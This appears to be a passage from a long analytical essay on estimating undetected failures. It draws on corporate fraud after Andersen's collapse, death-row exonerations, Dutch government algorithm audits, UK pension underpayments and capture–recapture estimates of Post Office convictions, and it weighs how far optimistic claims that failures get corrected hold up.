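Economists have used sudden scrutiny to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest American audit firms, approved the accounts of Enron and of about a fifth of the country's large listed companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen collapsed and its other clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to distrust accounts that Andersen had approved. Journalists and short sellers also searched its former clients for similar fraud.

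In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted frauds that had begun by the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. These frauds were already under way, so the prospect of extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

Let f be the share of companies committing fraud, and assume for now that it is the same in both groups. Let d be the chance that a fraud at an ordinary company comes to light, and a the chance at a former Andersen client. The share of companies with an exposed fraud is then f × d among ordinary companies and f × a among Andersen's former clients. Dividing one by the other removes f, which nobody knows:

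(f × d) / (f × a) = d / a

If the scrutiny uncovered every fraud at Andersen's former clients, a is one and the ratio equals d.

For example, auditors revealed 21 securities frauds (cases in which a company allegedly misled investors). The published ratio implies that seven were at former Andersen clients (1.98 per cent of those clients) and 14 at other companies (0.58 per cent). Dividing 0.58 by 1.98 gives a normal detection rate of 0.29. The table gives results for four measures of misconduct, using the same method to calculate the number in each group from the published totals and ratios.

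| Measure of misconduct | Former Andersen clients (of 353) | Other companies (of 2,404) | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud revealed by auditors | 7 | 14 | 0.29 |
| Corrections to published accounts, other than clerical ones | 51 | 117 | 0.34 |
| All securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 15 | 48 | 0.47 |
| Enforcement over accounting by the Securities and Exchange Commission | 13 | 46 | 0.52 |

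The rates differ partly because new auditors are better at finding some kinds of misconduct than others. They can spot a false entry in the accounts but are unlikely to discover price fixing, such as that for which shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's. The Securities and Exchange Commission also had little to gain from pursuing cases against a defunct audit firm. Dyck and colleagues therefore base their best estimate on the two measures that auditors could most easily affect, frauds revealed by auditors and corrections to accounts. Together these give a detection rate of 0.33 (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 0.45), which implies that about two in three frauds go undetected.

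They regard this hidden share as a lower bound, because the scrutiny probably missed some frauds at Andersen's former clients. If it found only 80 per cent of them, d would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26, and the hidden share would rise from 67 to 74 per cent. About a quarter of the clients that changed audit firms kept the same partner, who had moved to the new firm and may have been reluctant to question their own past work. The Enron scandal had also made auditors and regulators more alert everywhere, so the comparison companies were probably under more scrutiny than usual, which would also make the normal detection rate look higher than it is.

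The estimate could also be biased in the other direction, because a nervous new auditor might insist on correcting accounts that most auditors would have accepted. This would lower the ratio and make it seem that more misconduct had been hidden. By the same method, 41 per cent of large companies misreport their accounts in an average year, and Dyck and colleagues accept that some of this misreporting may be inconsequential. The lower bound for frauds revealed by auditors is based on only 21 cases, but it is more secure because that measure includes only lawsuits that survived dismissal and, if settled, were settled for at least $3 million.

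Many of the extra frauds found among Andersen's former clients would probably have stayed hidden without the scrutiny. If the scrutiny had only exposed them sooner, these companies should have had a lower rate of exposed fraud than other companies once the attention faded, but the two groups had similar rates between 2004 and 2006.

### Whether Andersen's clients were more fraudulent

The method fails if Andersen's clients committed more fraud than other companies. If they had committed twice as much, the ratio would have been 0.5 even if every fraud in both groups had been detected.

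Dyck and colleagues tested this by comparing Andersen's clients with other companies between 1998 and 2000. Shareholder lawsuits alleged securities fraud at 7.0 per cent of Andersen's clients and 8.5 per cent of the others. More of Andersen's clients had to correct their accounts (16.4 per cent, compared with 13.7 per cent of the others), but the difference could easily be due to chance. These comparisons include only misconduct that somebody caught, so the two groups may still have differed in how much went undetected.

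Two scores for predicting accounting fraud are more helpful. They are calculated from figures such as unpaid customer bills and sales growth, so a company can score badly even if nobody has caught it committing fraud. On one score, 32 per cent of Andersen's clients were above the warning level, compared with 41 per cent of other companies. After the economists adjusted for industry and other company characteristics, neither score differed significantly between the two groups. If the scores are reasonably good at detecting fraud, Andersen's clients were not unusually dishonest.

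A more serious problem is that Andersen had a larger share of its clients in communications and transport than other auditors did. Without those companies, the detection rate for frauds revealed by auditors doubles from 0.29 to 0.59. Judging by the figures, four of the seven Andersen cases were in that industry. The rate for corrections to accounts rises only from 0.34 to 0.36. Dyck and colleagues describe their results as substantially unchanged when they leave out particular industries, which is fair for the corrections but not for frauds revealed by auditors. The estimate that only a third of frauds come to light therefore depends mainly on the corrections, many of which may not have involved fraud.

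To estimate how common fraud is, the economists divided the share of companies whose frauds eventually came to light by the detection rate. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that was later exposed. Dividing by a detection rate of 0.33 gives about 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 7 to 14 per cent. Dividing by 0.47, their detection rate for securities fraud in general, gives 7.2 per cent. They had good reason to think 0.47 too high, but 7.2 per cent is the safer minimum.

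The detection rate for securities fraud was also lower at smaller companies, at 0.29 for those with less than $750 million in assets and 0.47 for larger ones. Dyck and colleagues think this is because lawyers have less to gain from suing a small company. A software fault with few victims could go undetected for the same reason.

### Innocent people under sentence of death

Criminal convictions are usually even harder to check. About 95 per cent of felony convictions in the United States come from negotiated guilty pleas, and few receive any later review. But courts review every death sentence on appeal, most of them repeatedly, and prisoners on death row nearly always have lawyers. This scrutiny begins whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. Death sentences make up less than 0.1 per cent of American prison sentences but account for about 12 per cent of known exonerations.

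Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, studied 7,482 people who received death sentences between 1973 and 2004. Only 117 of them, or 1.6 per cent, had been exonerated. But many had been on death row for just a few years, and exoneration takes ten years on average. Another 36 per cent had left death row and stayed in prison, usually for life. Much of the effort to find mistakes ended once the threat of execution was gone, and the exoneration rate fell to about an eighth of the rate on death row.

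The researchers estimated how many people would have been exonerated if everyone had remained under threat of execution. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, a form of survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients join a study at different times and some leave before it ends. The method calculates the exoneration rate in each period only among prisoners still under threat, then combines the rates.

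Suppose 1,000 people receive death sentences, and ten win exoneration in the first decade. At the end of that decade, courts change the sentences of 490 others to life imprisonment. Of the remaining 500, another ten win exoneration in the second decade. Twenty exonerations among 1,000 people is 2 per cent. The Kaplan–Meier method combines a rate of 1 per cent in the first decade with 2 per cent in the second:

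1 − (0.99 × 0.98) = 0.03, or 3 per cent

The extra percentage point represents people who would have won exoneration if they had stayed on death row.

For the real prisoners, the method estimated that 4.1 per cent would be exonerated within 21.4 years, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. It assumes that those who left death row would have been exonerated as often as those who stayed. That is doubtful because courts sometimes change a death sentence when they suspect that the prisoner is innocent, and they probably take special care to avoid executing innocent people.

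Gross and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation assuming that none of the executed prisoners would ever have won exoneration. Within 21.4 years, an estimated 2.2 per cent of prisoners won exoneration while under threat of execution and 48.3 per cent received a lesser sentence. If the prisoners with lesser sentences would have won exoneration 1.77 times as often as the average prisoner, the total is again 4.1 per cent:

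2.2 + (1.77 × 2.2 × 0.483) = 4.1

The researchers think that twice the average is a reasonable assumption, which would make the total slightly higher.

Exoneration does not prove innocence. If a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7 per cent. But the method also counts as guilty all 216 prisoners who stayed on death row for more than 21.4 years without being exonerated. The researchers expect that there are more innocent people in this group than guilty people among the exonerated, so they conclude that at least 4.1 per cent of those sentenced to death were innocent.

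The Death Penalty Information Center quotes Gross as saying that American courts had sentenced nearly 8,500 people to death since 1973, and that 138 had been exonerated. If 4.1 per cent were innocent, that is about 350 people, and roughly 40 per cent of them had been exonerated. Some of the others may be exonerated later, but most of the mistakes had not come to light, even in the cases that American courts examine most closely.

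The 4.1 per cent does not apply to convictions for other crimes. Gross and colleagues suggest that false convictions may be more common in murder cases, because prosecutors are under pressure to pursue these cases even when the evidence is weak. But mistakes in less serious cases are probably discovered less often, because hardly anyone looks for them. A sub-postmaster who pleaded guilty to false accounting in 2003 could expect far less help than a prisoner on death row.

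The paper also describes a simple version of the survivorship mistake. In 2006 the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027 per cent. That figure came from dividing known exonerations, nearly all of them in murder or rape cases, by the number of all felony convictions. It would be correct only if every false conviction had already been discovered.

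### Audits of Dutch algorithms

Public auditors can examine government software without waiting for victims to complain. The Netherlands Court of Audit reviewed nine government algorithms and found that six failed to meet basic requirements (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). The auditors wanted a variety of types and policy areas, but they also chose algorithms that had a large effect on citizens and businesses or were especially risky if used irresponsibly, so the failure rate among all government algorithms could be much lower. Even if they had chosen the nine at random, six failures would plausibly fit an overall rate anywhere from 30 to 93 per cent.

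An agency could also fail the audit for weaknesses that could lead to wrong decisions but are not evidence that it had been making them for years. The police did not check their crime prediction system for bias. The office responsible for identity data could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. Three other bodies, which handled housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic support for businesses, had weak general controls over their IT systems.

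Passing an audit would not have ruled out a failure either. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) lists three algorithms that passed, including one that matches traffic fines to number plates. An audit of this kind would probably have criticised Horizon, because Fujitsu's staff had unrestricted access to branch accounts. But Robodebt could have had excellent access controls and still unlawfully averaged people's income. To estimate how many long-running failures there are, auditors would have to check a sample of decisions against the law and the facts.

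A more recent Dutch inspection did find a long-running failure. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the probation service used algorithms to estimate whether people would reoffend in about 44,000 cases a year. Judges use the resulting reports when deciding on sentences and early release. Since 2018, the service had been applying the formula for convicted people to suspects, and vice versa. The algorithm, OxRec, also did not account for serious psychological problems and relied on old data about Swedish prisoners.

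In most cases these faults made the risk look lower than it was. People who received a low score had no reason to complain, and anyone harmed by a person released too early would have struggled to trace the decision to a formula. Victims were therefore unlikely to find one another and go to the press, which is how such failures are usually exposed. Researchers had warned the justice ministry about OxRec in 2020, but their concern was that its use of postcodes could lead to ethnic profiling. The service stopped using the algorithms after the inspection. Its director could not rule out that some people had been released too early or given longer sentences, though she thought this very unlikely.

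The inspection was part of a wider study of government algorithms that followed the childcare benefits scandal and another over student loans. The inspection shows that an audit can find failures that victims would probably not expose, but a single discovery is weak evidence of how many such failures exist.

Auditors would also need a complete list of systems before drawing a random sample. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) asked 70 government organisations about their AI systems and counted 433. Only 5 per cent were in the public register, so a researcher sampling from it would have missed nearly all of them. Even the full count covers only AI, so it would leave out an ordinary accounting program like Horizon.

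### Random checks of benefit awards

Auditors can also sample payments, for which complete lists usually exist. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses samples to estimate how much it loses to fraud and error. But its checks failed to reveal that it had been underpaying many state pensions for decades.

Before the rules changed in 2016, some pensioners became entitled to more money when their husband or wife retired or died, or when they turned 80. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021) explains that caseworkers often had to set a computer reminder by hand to have the payment reviewed at the right time. Sometimes they forgot, and sometimes they set the reminder but the Department for Work and Pensions gave priority to new claims and nobody acted on it. The department estimated in 2021 that it had underpaid 134,000 people and owed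 £1,053 million to those it could trace, an average of about £8,900 each. The earliest underpayment found by then dated from 1985.

The total was large, but it had built up slowly and came to about £85 over the whole period for each of the 12.4 million people receiving a state pension. According to the National Audit Office, the amount in any one year was too small for the department's sampling to reveal a significant problem. Routine quality checks did not help much either, because from 2009 they concentrated on recent changes, such as a new address, and did not check whether the whole pension was right.

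Sampling could have revealed the problem if officials had looked at the causes of errors as well as the money lost. About 0.9 per cent of people on the older type of pension were affected, so a random sample of 1,000 would have included about nine of them. Three or four would probably have been missing money linked to a spouse's contributions, about three would have been widowed and two or three would have been over 80. Separately, these would look like ordinary clerical mistakes, and the department did not routinely check whether the errors it found had a common cause.

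The problem became public after Steve Webb, a former pensions minister, and Tanya Jefferies, a journalist, began sending the department examples in January 2020. The department confirmed a significant problem that August, after a full scan of its records. By September 2021 it was carrying out its fifth review in three years of systematic benefit underpayments. The department had usually destroyed a pensioner's records four years after the pensioner and any spouse had died, which made some of the oldest underpayments difficult to correct.

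The pension errors were mainly human, so they don't exactly fit the definition of a long-running software failure. A fault in the rule itself could be even harder to find by sampling. If Australian officials had rechecked 1,000 benefit awards using income apportionment, the unlawful method they believed was correct, they would have approved the errors it caused. A larger sample would not have helped. The checkers would have needed to work out each award from the law, without relying on the agency's instructions.

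### Applying the estimates to software

The finding that about a third of corporate frauds come to light may not apply to software failures. Fraudsters know what they are doing and try to hide it, whereas a benefit office may not know that its formula is wrong. The formula's effects also appear in thousands of letters and payments that recipients can check. These differences could make software failures easier to expose than fraud.

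Other differences would make software failures harder to expose than frauds. Short sellers and lawyers can profit from uncovering a fraud, but nobody makes money from finding that a stranger's benefit is A$60 too low. Large listed companies must publish accounts, while government agencies often keep their code and error logs private. An institution that discovers a fault may also start to conceal it, as the Post Office did, which makes the failure more like a fraud. The exposure rate for software failures could therefore be higher or lower than a third.

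Researchers could still use the same method. Suppose a software supplier goes bankrupt because of a bad property investment, and 50 agencies must replace its systems. While testing the replacements, the new contractors recalculate old cases and find long-running failures at six agencies, or 12 per cent. Over the same period, outsiders expose such failures at six of 200 similar agencies with other suppliers, or 3 per cent. The ratio is 0.25, so normal scrutiny exposes at most a quarter of failures, provided the two groups had equally good software to begin with.

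A supplier that collapsed because of its own faulty software would not provide a fair comparison, since its other systems would probably be worse than average. Checking Fujitsu's other government contracts after Horizon could uncover more failures, but it would not give a reliable exposure rate for software in general. The number of failures found would also be small. Dyck and colleagues studied 2,757 companies and found only 21 frauds revealed by auditors. In the example with 50 agencies, finding three failures instead of six would double the estimated exposure rate.

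## Estimating undetected failures from overlapping lists

Random audits and sudden scrutiny both require someone to examine systems afresh, but where two groups have already searched for the same failures, a researcher may be able to estimate how many both missed by comparing their lists. If most of the cases on one list are also on the other, the two groups have probably found nearly all the failures, but if hardly any are, many more probably remain undetected.

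The method is called capture–recapture and comes from counting wildlife. The Danish biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen used it in 1896 to study plaice. Suppose a biologist nets 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later she nets 80 fish, and 20 of them have marks. Since a quarter of the second catch was marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake, which makes about 400. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ cases, with m in common, the estimated total is:

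n₁ × n₂ / m

For the lake, that is 100 × 80 / 20 = 400.

The share of the second catch that was already marked, m/n₂, estimates the share of the population in the first catch. If the population is long-running failures and the first catch is all those that outsiders have exposed, m/n₂ estimates the exposure rate, d.

### Counting faults in a program

Software developers use the same reasoning to estimate how many faults remain in a program. One way is to plant faults. Suppose a developer adds 50, and testers who don't know where they are find 40 of them along with 24 real faults. If the real faults were as easy to find as the planted ones, the testers found 80 per cent of both, which means there were 30 real faults and six remain. Planted faults may be easier to find, though, in which case the testers found less than 80 per cent of the real ones and more than six remain.

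Developers can also estimate how many defects remain undetected by comparing the findings of inspectors who check the same work separately. With two inspectors, the estimate requires the number of defects that only one of them found, counted for each inspector, and the number that both found, according to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017). *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains that the result helps a team decide whether to stop inspecting, but that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors.

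*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies the method to programs tested by a crowd of outside workers. In its worked example, six samples of test results contain 12 different bugs, seven of which appear in only one sample. Because the samples overlap so little, the formula gives an estimate of 24 bugs in total, twice the number found. More elaborate versions of the method account for differences in how hard bugs are to find and how good testers are at finding them.

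A software team can have its reviewers work independently, give them all the same version of the program, and check whether two reports describe the same fault. Researchers using lists that others made for other purposes have much less control.

### Four assumptions

The simple formula assumes the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example from Norway, where the police and labour inspectors are notified of a death at work. The doctor who certifies the death may then learn from them that it was work-related. The same deaths therefore tend to enter several registers, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. If being on one list made a case less likely to be on the other, the estimate would be too high.

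Officials can also pass cases directly from one list to another. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, compare this to setting aside some fish from the first net and adding them to the second catch. They examined three lists of people in England who used opiates or crack cocaine in 2009–10: those in treatment, those arrested for drug possession and those on probation. An arrest can lead to probation, so many people were on both of those lists. Applying the simple formula to those two lists alone gives an estimate of about 168,000 users in total, fewer than the 192,551 different people on the three lists.

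If the two searches are independent, the formula also requires every case to have the same chance of being found in at least one of them. If the biologist's second catch is a fair sample of the lake, its share of marked fish will be about right even if her first net caught mostly large fish. But if both nets catch large fish more easily, she will catch too many marked ones and underestimate the total. *Reliability of Different Mark-Recapture Methods for Population Size Estimation* tested several methods on animals that varied in how easy they were to catch. In the first two of five study periods, all but one method gave totals below the reference figure, although the later results were mixed.

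The other two assumptions are that researchers match cases correctly and that the population stays the same between searches. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia based on two counts, explains why violating either assumption makes the estimate too high. The overlap is too small if researchers don't realise they have counted the same child twice, or if a child leaves before the second count. The counts also had independence problems, because the outreach workers doing them probably went to familiar places both times. In some cases there were fewer than ten matches, which made the results less precise.

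### Post Office convictions from the 1990s

On 6 January 2026, Amanda Pearce of the CCRC gave the Business and Trade Committee enough figures for a two-list calculation. At the government's request, the Post Office had listed about 480 convictions from the 1990s to help identify people convicted because of Capture, the accounting program that preceded Horizon. The CCRC had 28 live cases of its own, and only seven were on the Post Office's list. The calculation below is an illustration, and neither Pearce nor the CCRC made it.

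The simple formula gives 480 × 28 / 7 = 1,920 convictions. It tends to give totals that are too high when the overlap is small, so the statistician D. G. Chapman proposed a correction in 1951:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 481 × 29 / 8 − 1 ≈ 1,740

The usual formula for the variance of this estimate gives:

(481 × 29 × 473 × 21) / (8² × 9) ≈ 240,500

The square root, about 490, is the standard error. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 1,740 gives a rough 95 per cent interval of 780 to 2,700. The interval is wide mainly because there were only seven matches. It accounts only for chance error, not for errors caused by broken assumptions.

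Several assumptions probably did not hold. Because some entries on the Post Office's list had no name, a few of the CCRC's other 21 cases may have been on it without anyone recognising them. Any applicants convicted in the 1980s, before Capture existed, could not have been on a list of convictions from the 1990s and should not count towards the 28. The table shows how much such small changes would affect the estimate.

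| Assumption | Simple estimate |
|---|---|
| Figures as Pearce gave them | 1,920 |
| Four of the 28 cases date from the 1980s | 1,646 |
| Three entries without names are CCRC cases | 1,344 |
| Both | 1,152 |

It is also unclear when the CCRC had 28 cases. Pearce seemed to be describing January 2025, when the CCRC received the list. But *Post Office scandal* (Robinson, 2025) reported in late February that the CCRC had received 21 Capture cases, up from about eight before Christmas. The two figures may count different things. If the CCRC compared its cases with the list before all 28 had arrived, there may be more than seven matches, which would make the estimate too high.

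Uneven chances of inclusion probably push the estimate the other way. Nigel Railton, the Post Office's chair, told the Business and Trade Committee that some of the records going back to 1992 exist only on paper. If records survive better for later convictions, those convictions are more likely to be on the Post Office's list. People convicted later are also more likely to be alive to apply to the CCRC. According to the CCRC's *Post Office Cases*, the government told people in December 2024 to contact the commission if they thought Capture had led to their conviction. The CCRC says Narinder Aujla did so in June 2025, after learning of the concerns about the software. Anyone who had died or hadn't heard the news could be missing from both the CCRC's list and the Post Office's.

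The CCRC says that the Post Office has prosecuted "over 700" sub-postmasters since the early 1990s, but this figure is not much help in checking the result. A total close to 700 would rule out 1,740 convictions in the 1990s alone. But subtracting the 480 listed convictions from that total would leave only about 220 prosecutions for all the Horizon years, when courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people. The figures may cover different groups of staff and different prosecutors, so 700 is best treated as a minimum.

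Even a perfect estimate would count convictions of every kind, including those of people who did steal. The CCRC has turned down more than half of the applications it has received in pre-Horizon cases. Counting only the convictions that software may have caused is harder. The Post Office had marked 31 entries on its list as possible Capture cases, but none of the seven entries that matched the CCRC's cases was among them, so the simple formula would divide by zero. The CCRC later referred two of those seven to the appeal courts, one over Capture and the other over a payment terminal system. Pearce told MPs that the list was "not reliable".

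### Counting whole scandals

A researcher could apply the same calculation to failures instead of convictions, for instance by comparing faulty systems that newspapers have reported with those that courts have ruled against. Suppose there are 100 long-running failures. The press finds 30, the courts find 20, and six appear on both lists. The formula gives the correct total, 30 × 20 / 6 = 100.

Suppose that lawyers read the newspaper stories and successfully sue over 12 of the 24 failures that the courts would otherwise have missed. The courts' list grows to 32 and the overlap to 18, so the estimate falls to 30 × 32 / 18, or about 53. The two lists still contain the same 44 failures between them and 56 are still hidden, but the researcher now estimates that only nine are.

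Cases pass between lists in this way, as Horizon did from Computer Weekly to the High Court, and auditors and campaigners read the same stories. Jones and colleagues measured the effect of such referrals in a simulated population of 200,000 people. They made three independent lists, then referred 20 per cent of the people on one list and 30 per cent of those on another to the third. A standard calculation that assumed independence gave an estimate of 154,400 people.

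Even without referrals, the estimate is likely to be too low, because the press and the courts both find it easier to deal with failures that have many victims and clear proof. Suppose that 100 of 200 failures are conspicuous, with an 80 per cent chance of getting onto each list, and the other 100 are obscure, with a 10 per cent chance. If the press and the courts never communicate, each will find about 90 failures, with about 65 in common. The two lists will then contain about 115 different failures, and the formula will give a total of about 125. A researcher would conclude that 92 per cent of failures have come to light, when the true figure is 57.5 per cent.

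Some errors would make the estimate too high. A claim that ends in a confidential settlement may appear in court records but never in a newspaper. One list may treat Horizon and Capture as a single Post Office scandal while the other counts them separately, so a researcher misses a match. The set of faulty systems also changes over time, and a list compiled in 2010 could not include the unlawful benefit cancellations that began in Australia in 2022. These errors could partly cancel out the effect of shared cases, but nobody can tell by how much from the lists alone.

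Capture–recapture can estimate how many failures both searches missed by chance, but not how many neither could have found. If there were 900 of these in addition to the original 100, the press would still find 30 failures and the courts 20, with six on both lists, and the estimate would still be 100. A failure could be this well hidden if its victims had no reason to suspect anything and the institution had destroyed its records.

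### Lists that could support an estimate

An additional list lets researchers check whether the others are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists for this reason, but found only one study that had done so. But even with three lists of drug users, Jones and colleagues still found four statistical models that fitted the data perfectly but made different assumptions about how the lists were related. The models' estimates ranged from 288,000 to 927,000 users. The highest would have meant that 2.7 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 used these drugs, which experts considered infeasible.

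Jones and colleagues advise choosing lists that don't take cases from one another. Where this is impossible, they suggest recording when each case entered each list and who referred it, so that researchers can remove cases that were passed from one list to another. A journalist listing software failures, for example, might record that a tip came from a claimant's lawyer. The compilers would also need to cover the same institutions and years and agree on what counts as one failure.

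The most useful addition would be a list from a thorough random audit, which could include obscure failures as readily as obvious ones. Only one list needs to give every failure an equal chance of being included, so the press's preference for large scandals would not matter.

Suppose the audit finds 20 long-running failures, and outsiders had already exposed five of them. The exposure rate is about 5/20, or 25 per cent. If outsiders have exposed 30 long-running failures in all, the total number of such failures is about 30 × 20 / 5 = 120. With only 20 failures in the audit, the true exposure rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 50 per cent, but even the top of that range would mean outsiders miss about half of all long-running failures.

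## Which optimistic claims survive the selection effect

Until someone does a random audit of this kind, the share of long-running software failures that outsiders expose will stay uncertain. How much this matters depends on the optimist's claim. "Failures get corrected" could mean that some do, that most do or that the worst ones do. An optimist may also mean that any failures that stayed hidden cannot have been catastrophic, since society still works.

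### Some entrenched failures get corrected

One case is enough to prove that an institution can correct a software failure it has defended, and Robodebt is such a case. The Australian government defended income averaging for three years, then stopped it and refunded nearly all the money it had taken. The selection effect doesn't weaken the claim, because the claim would be true even if a thousand other failures were still hidden.

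The claim is modest but useful, because it refutes the fatalistic view that an institution with public money, good lawyers and control of the records can always hold out. But it doesn't establish how likely correction is. Estimating that also requires knowing how many failures were never corrected.

### Most long-running failures get corrected

The claim that most software failures are corrected depends on the exposure rate, which a list of corrected scandals cannot supply. The nearest measured figure, from corporate fraud, is about a third. If that held for software and the authorities corrected 90 per cent of exposed failures, institutions would have to correct more than 30 per cent of the hidden ones on their own for a majority of all failures to be corrected. If half of failures were exposed, they would have to correct more than 10 per cent of the hidden ones.

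Quiet correction on that scale is plausible mainly for small failures, and outsiders might expose software failures more often than frauds. The claim could therefore be true, but Horizon and Robodebt provide very little evidence for it.

### The worst failures get corrected

An optimist may concede that many small failures stay hidden but argue that large ones are too conspicuous to miss. Suppose outsiders expose 10 per cent of 90 failures with 100 victims each, and 80 per cent of ten failures with 10,000 victims each.

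| | Small failures | Large failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Exposed | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| All victims | 9,000 | 100,000 | 109,000 |
| Victims of exposed failures | 900 | 80,000 | 80,900 |

Outsiders expose only 17 per cent of the failures, but those failures account for 74 per cent of the victims. If the authorities then correct 90 per cent of exposed failures, large or small, correction reaches about two-thirds of the people harmed. This is a much better defence of optimism than the claim about most failures, for someone who cares more about people than about the number of faulty systems.

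However, this result depends almost entirely on the assumption that outsiders expose 80 per cent of large failures. If they expose only 40 per cent, the share of victims whose failures are exposed falls to 38 per cent. Even at 80 per cent, two large failures stay hidden, and they account for 20,000 of the 28,100 victims of unexposed failures. The count also gives every victim equal weight, although a hundred wrongful prison sentences are worse than ten thousand small underpayments.

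News coverage of natural disasters offers a partial test, because researchers have databases that include disasters the press ignored. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that coverage in other countries was strongly related to the number of deaths. According to a summary by the University of Warwick, this coverage increases sharply above about 20 deaths. This supports the optimist, but the type of disaster also matters. An earthquake raises the volume of articles by 7.4 per cent, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures bring no systematic increase.

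*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, by Eisensee and Strömberg, found a similar pattern on American television, using about 5,200 disasters between 1968 and 2002. The main networks' evening news covered around 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5 per cent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages, even though droughts killed far more people on average than volcanoes. After adjusting for deaths, the number of people affected, the country and the date, the paper estimates that a food shortage had to kill 38,920 times as many people as a volcano to have the same expected coverage. That ratio is probably very imprecise, since the data included only 38 food shortages and 102 volcanic disasters, but the gap in raw coverage is hard to dismiss.

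Coverage also affected who got help. A disaster during the Olympic Games, when the networks had less time for other news, had to kill about three times as many people to have the same chance of receiving American government relief as one at another time. Something similar could happen to exposed software failures that compete with bigger stories.

People living through a drought know about it even if American television ignores it, so these studies measure how much attention a problem gets more than whether it comes to light. Hospital records come closer to measuring the latter. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 study by the inspector general of the US health department, examined the medical records of 780 randomly chosen patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. Reviewers identified 302 cases in which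 medical care had harmed a patient, then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported each one internally. The hospitals answered for 293 cases, of which staff had reported 40, or 14 per cent.

Staff reported only two of the 18 cases that ended in death or permanent disability, which is no better than the overall rate. Reporting depended more on the type of event than on its severity. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of the 17 cases linked to catheters. Administrators explained that a fall happens at a single moment and is easy to identify, whereas a condition such as a blood clot develops over time.

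HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a follow-up on patients discharged in 2018, found that hospitals were still missing about half of such cases, often because they defined harm narrowly. Severe cases were again no more likely to be on record, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. An optimist therefore can't assume that staff notice the worst failures. These figures cover only hospitals' own systems, though, and severity could matter more for public exposure, because a dead patient's family may complain or sue.

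### How a large failure can stay out of sight

One reason some faults stay hidden is that their harm is spread thinly. A fault that takes £20 from each of five million people does the same £100 million of damage as one that takes £100,000 from each of a thousand, but only the second group is likely to hire lawyers. Income apportionment may have distorted millions of Australian benefit debts, mostly by small amounts, and it stayed out of public view for about three decades.

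People may also disbelieve the victims. More severe harm can then be less visible, because a harsher accusation does more damage to a victim's credibility as well as to their life. A sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall was at first a customer complaining about Horizon. After a conviction for false accounting, the same complaint sounded like an excuse, because the sub-postmaster now had a criminal record and a motive to blame the computer.

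Some harm is visible only in statistics. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, nearly 16,000 positive Covid tests in England did not reach the contact tracers on time. *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, by Fetzer and Graeber, attributes the delay to a spreadsheet that had reached its row limit and cut off the remaining cases. The people tested still got their results, but tracers warned these people's contacts about three days late. Anyone who caught the virus as a result had no way to know that the spreadsheet error was the cause.

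Fetzer and Graeber compared areas of England that had, by chance, more or fewer of the missing cases. They estimated that the error was associated with more than 125,000 extra infections and over 1,500 extra deaths. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, followed the reported contacts of people whose records were delayed, and those contacts' own contacts. Their comparison group was 43,742 other people who tested positive at about the same time. In the delayed group, 7.9 per cent of the contacts' contacts outside the household became infected, compared with 5.9 per cent in the other group. Hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly.

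Neither result is conclusive. Deaths were so rare among the people Findlater and colleagues followed that the study could have missed a small difference, and it could not count people whom nobody had named as a contact. In Johns Hopkins NCRC's *Does contact tracing work?* (2021), reviewers called the higher estimate strong evidence that tracing works, but thought an effect that large might require implausibly successful tracing. Researchers know the error's dates and which cases it delayed, but still disagree about whether it led to over a thousand deaths or too few to measure. Officials discovered this error quickly. If they had not, the death toll would hardly have helped anyone find it, because those deaths would have been hard to distinguish from the much larger number the epidemic was causing anyway.

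Both studies needed unaffected people or less affected areas for comparison. If a fault affects everyone in a country the same way from the day the system starts, no such group exists. Researchers can compare the years before and after, but other things also change over that time. Someone could have checked whether branches with Horizon were reporting more shortfalls than branches still waiting for it, but only while the Post Office was installing the system.

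The claim about the worst failures is therefore most convincing when the harm is sudden and concentrated and others readily believe the victims. It is much less reassuring about harm that is slow or spread thinly across many people, even when the total is large.

### Whatever stayed hidden cannot have been catastrophic

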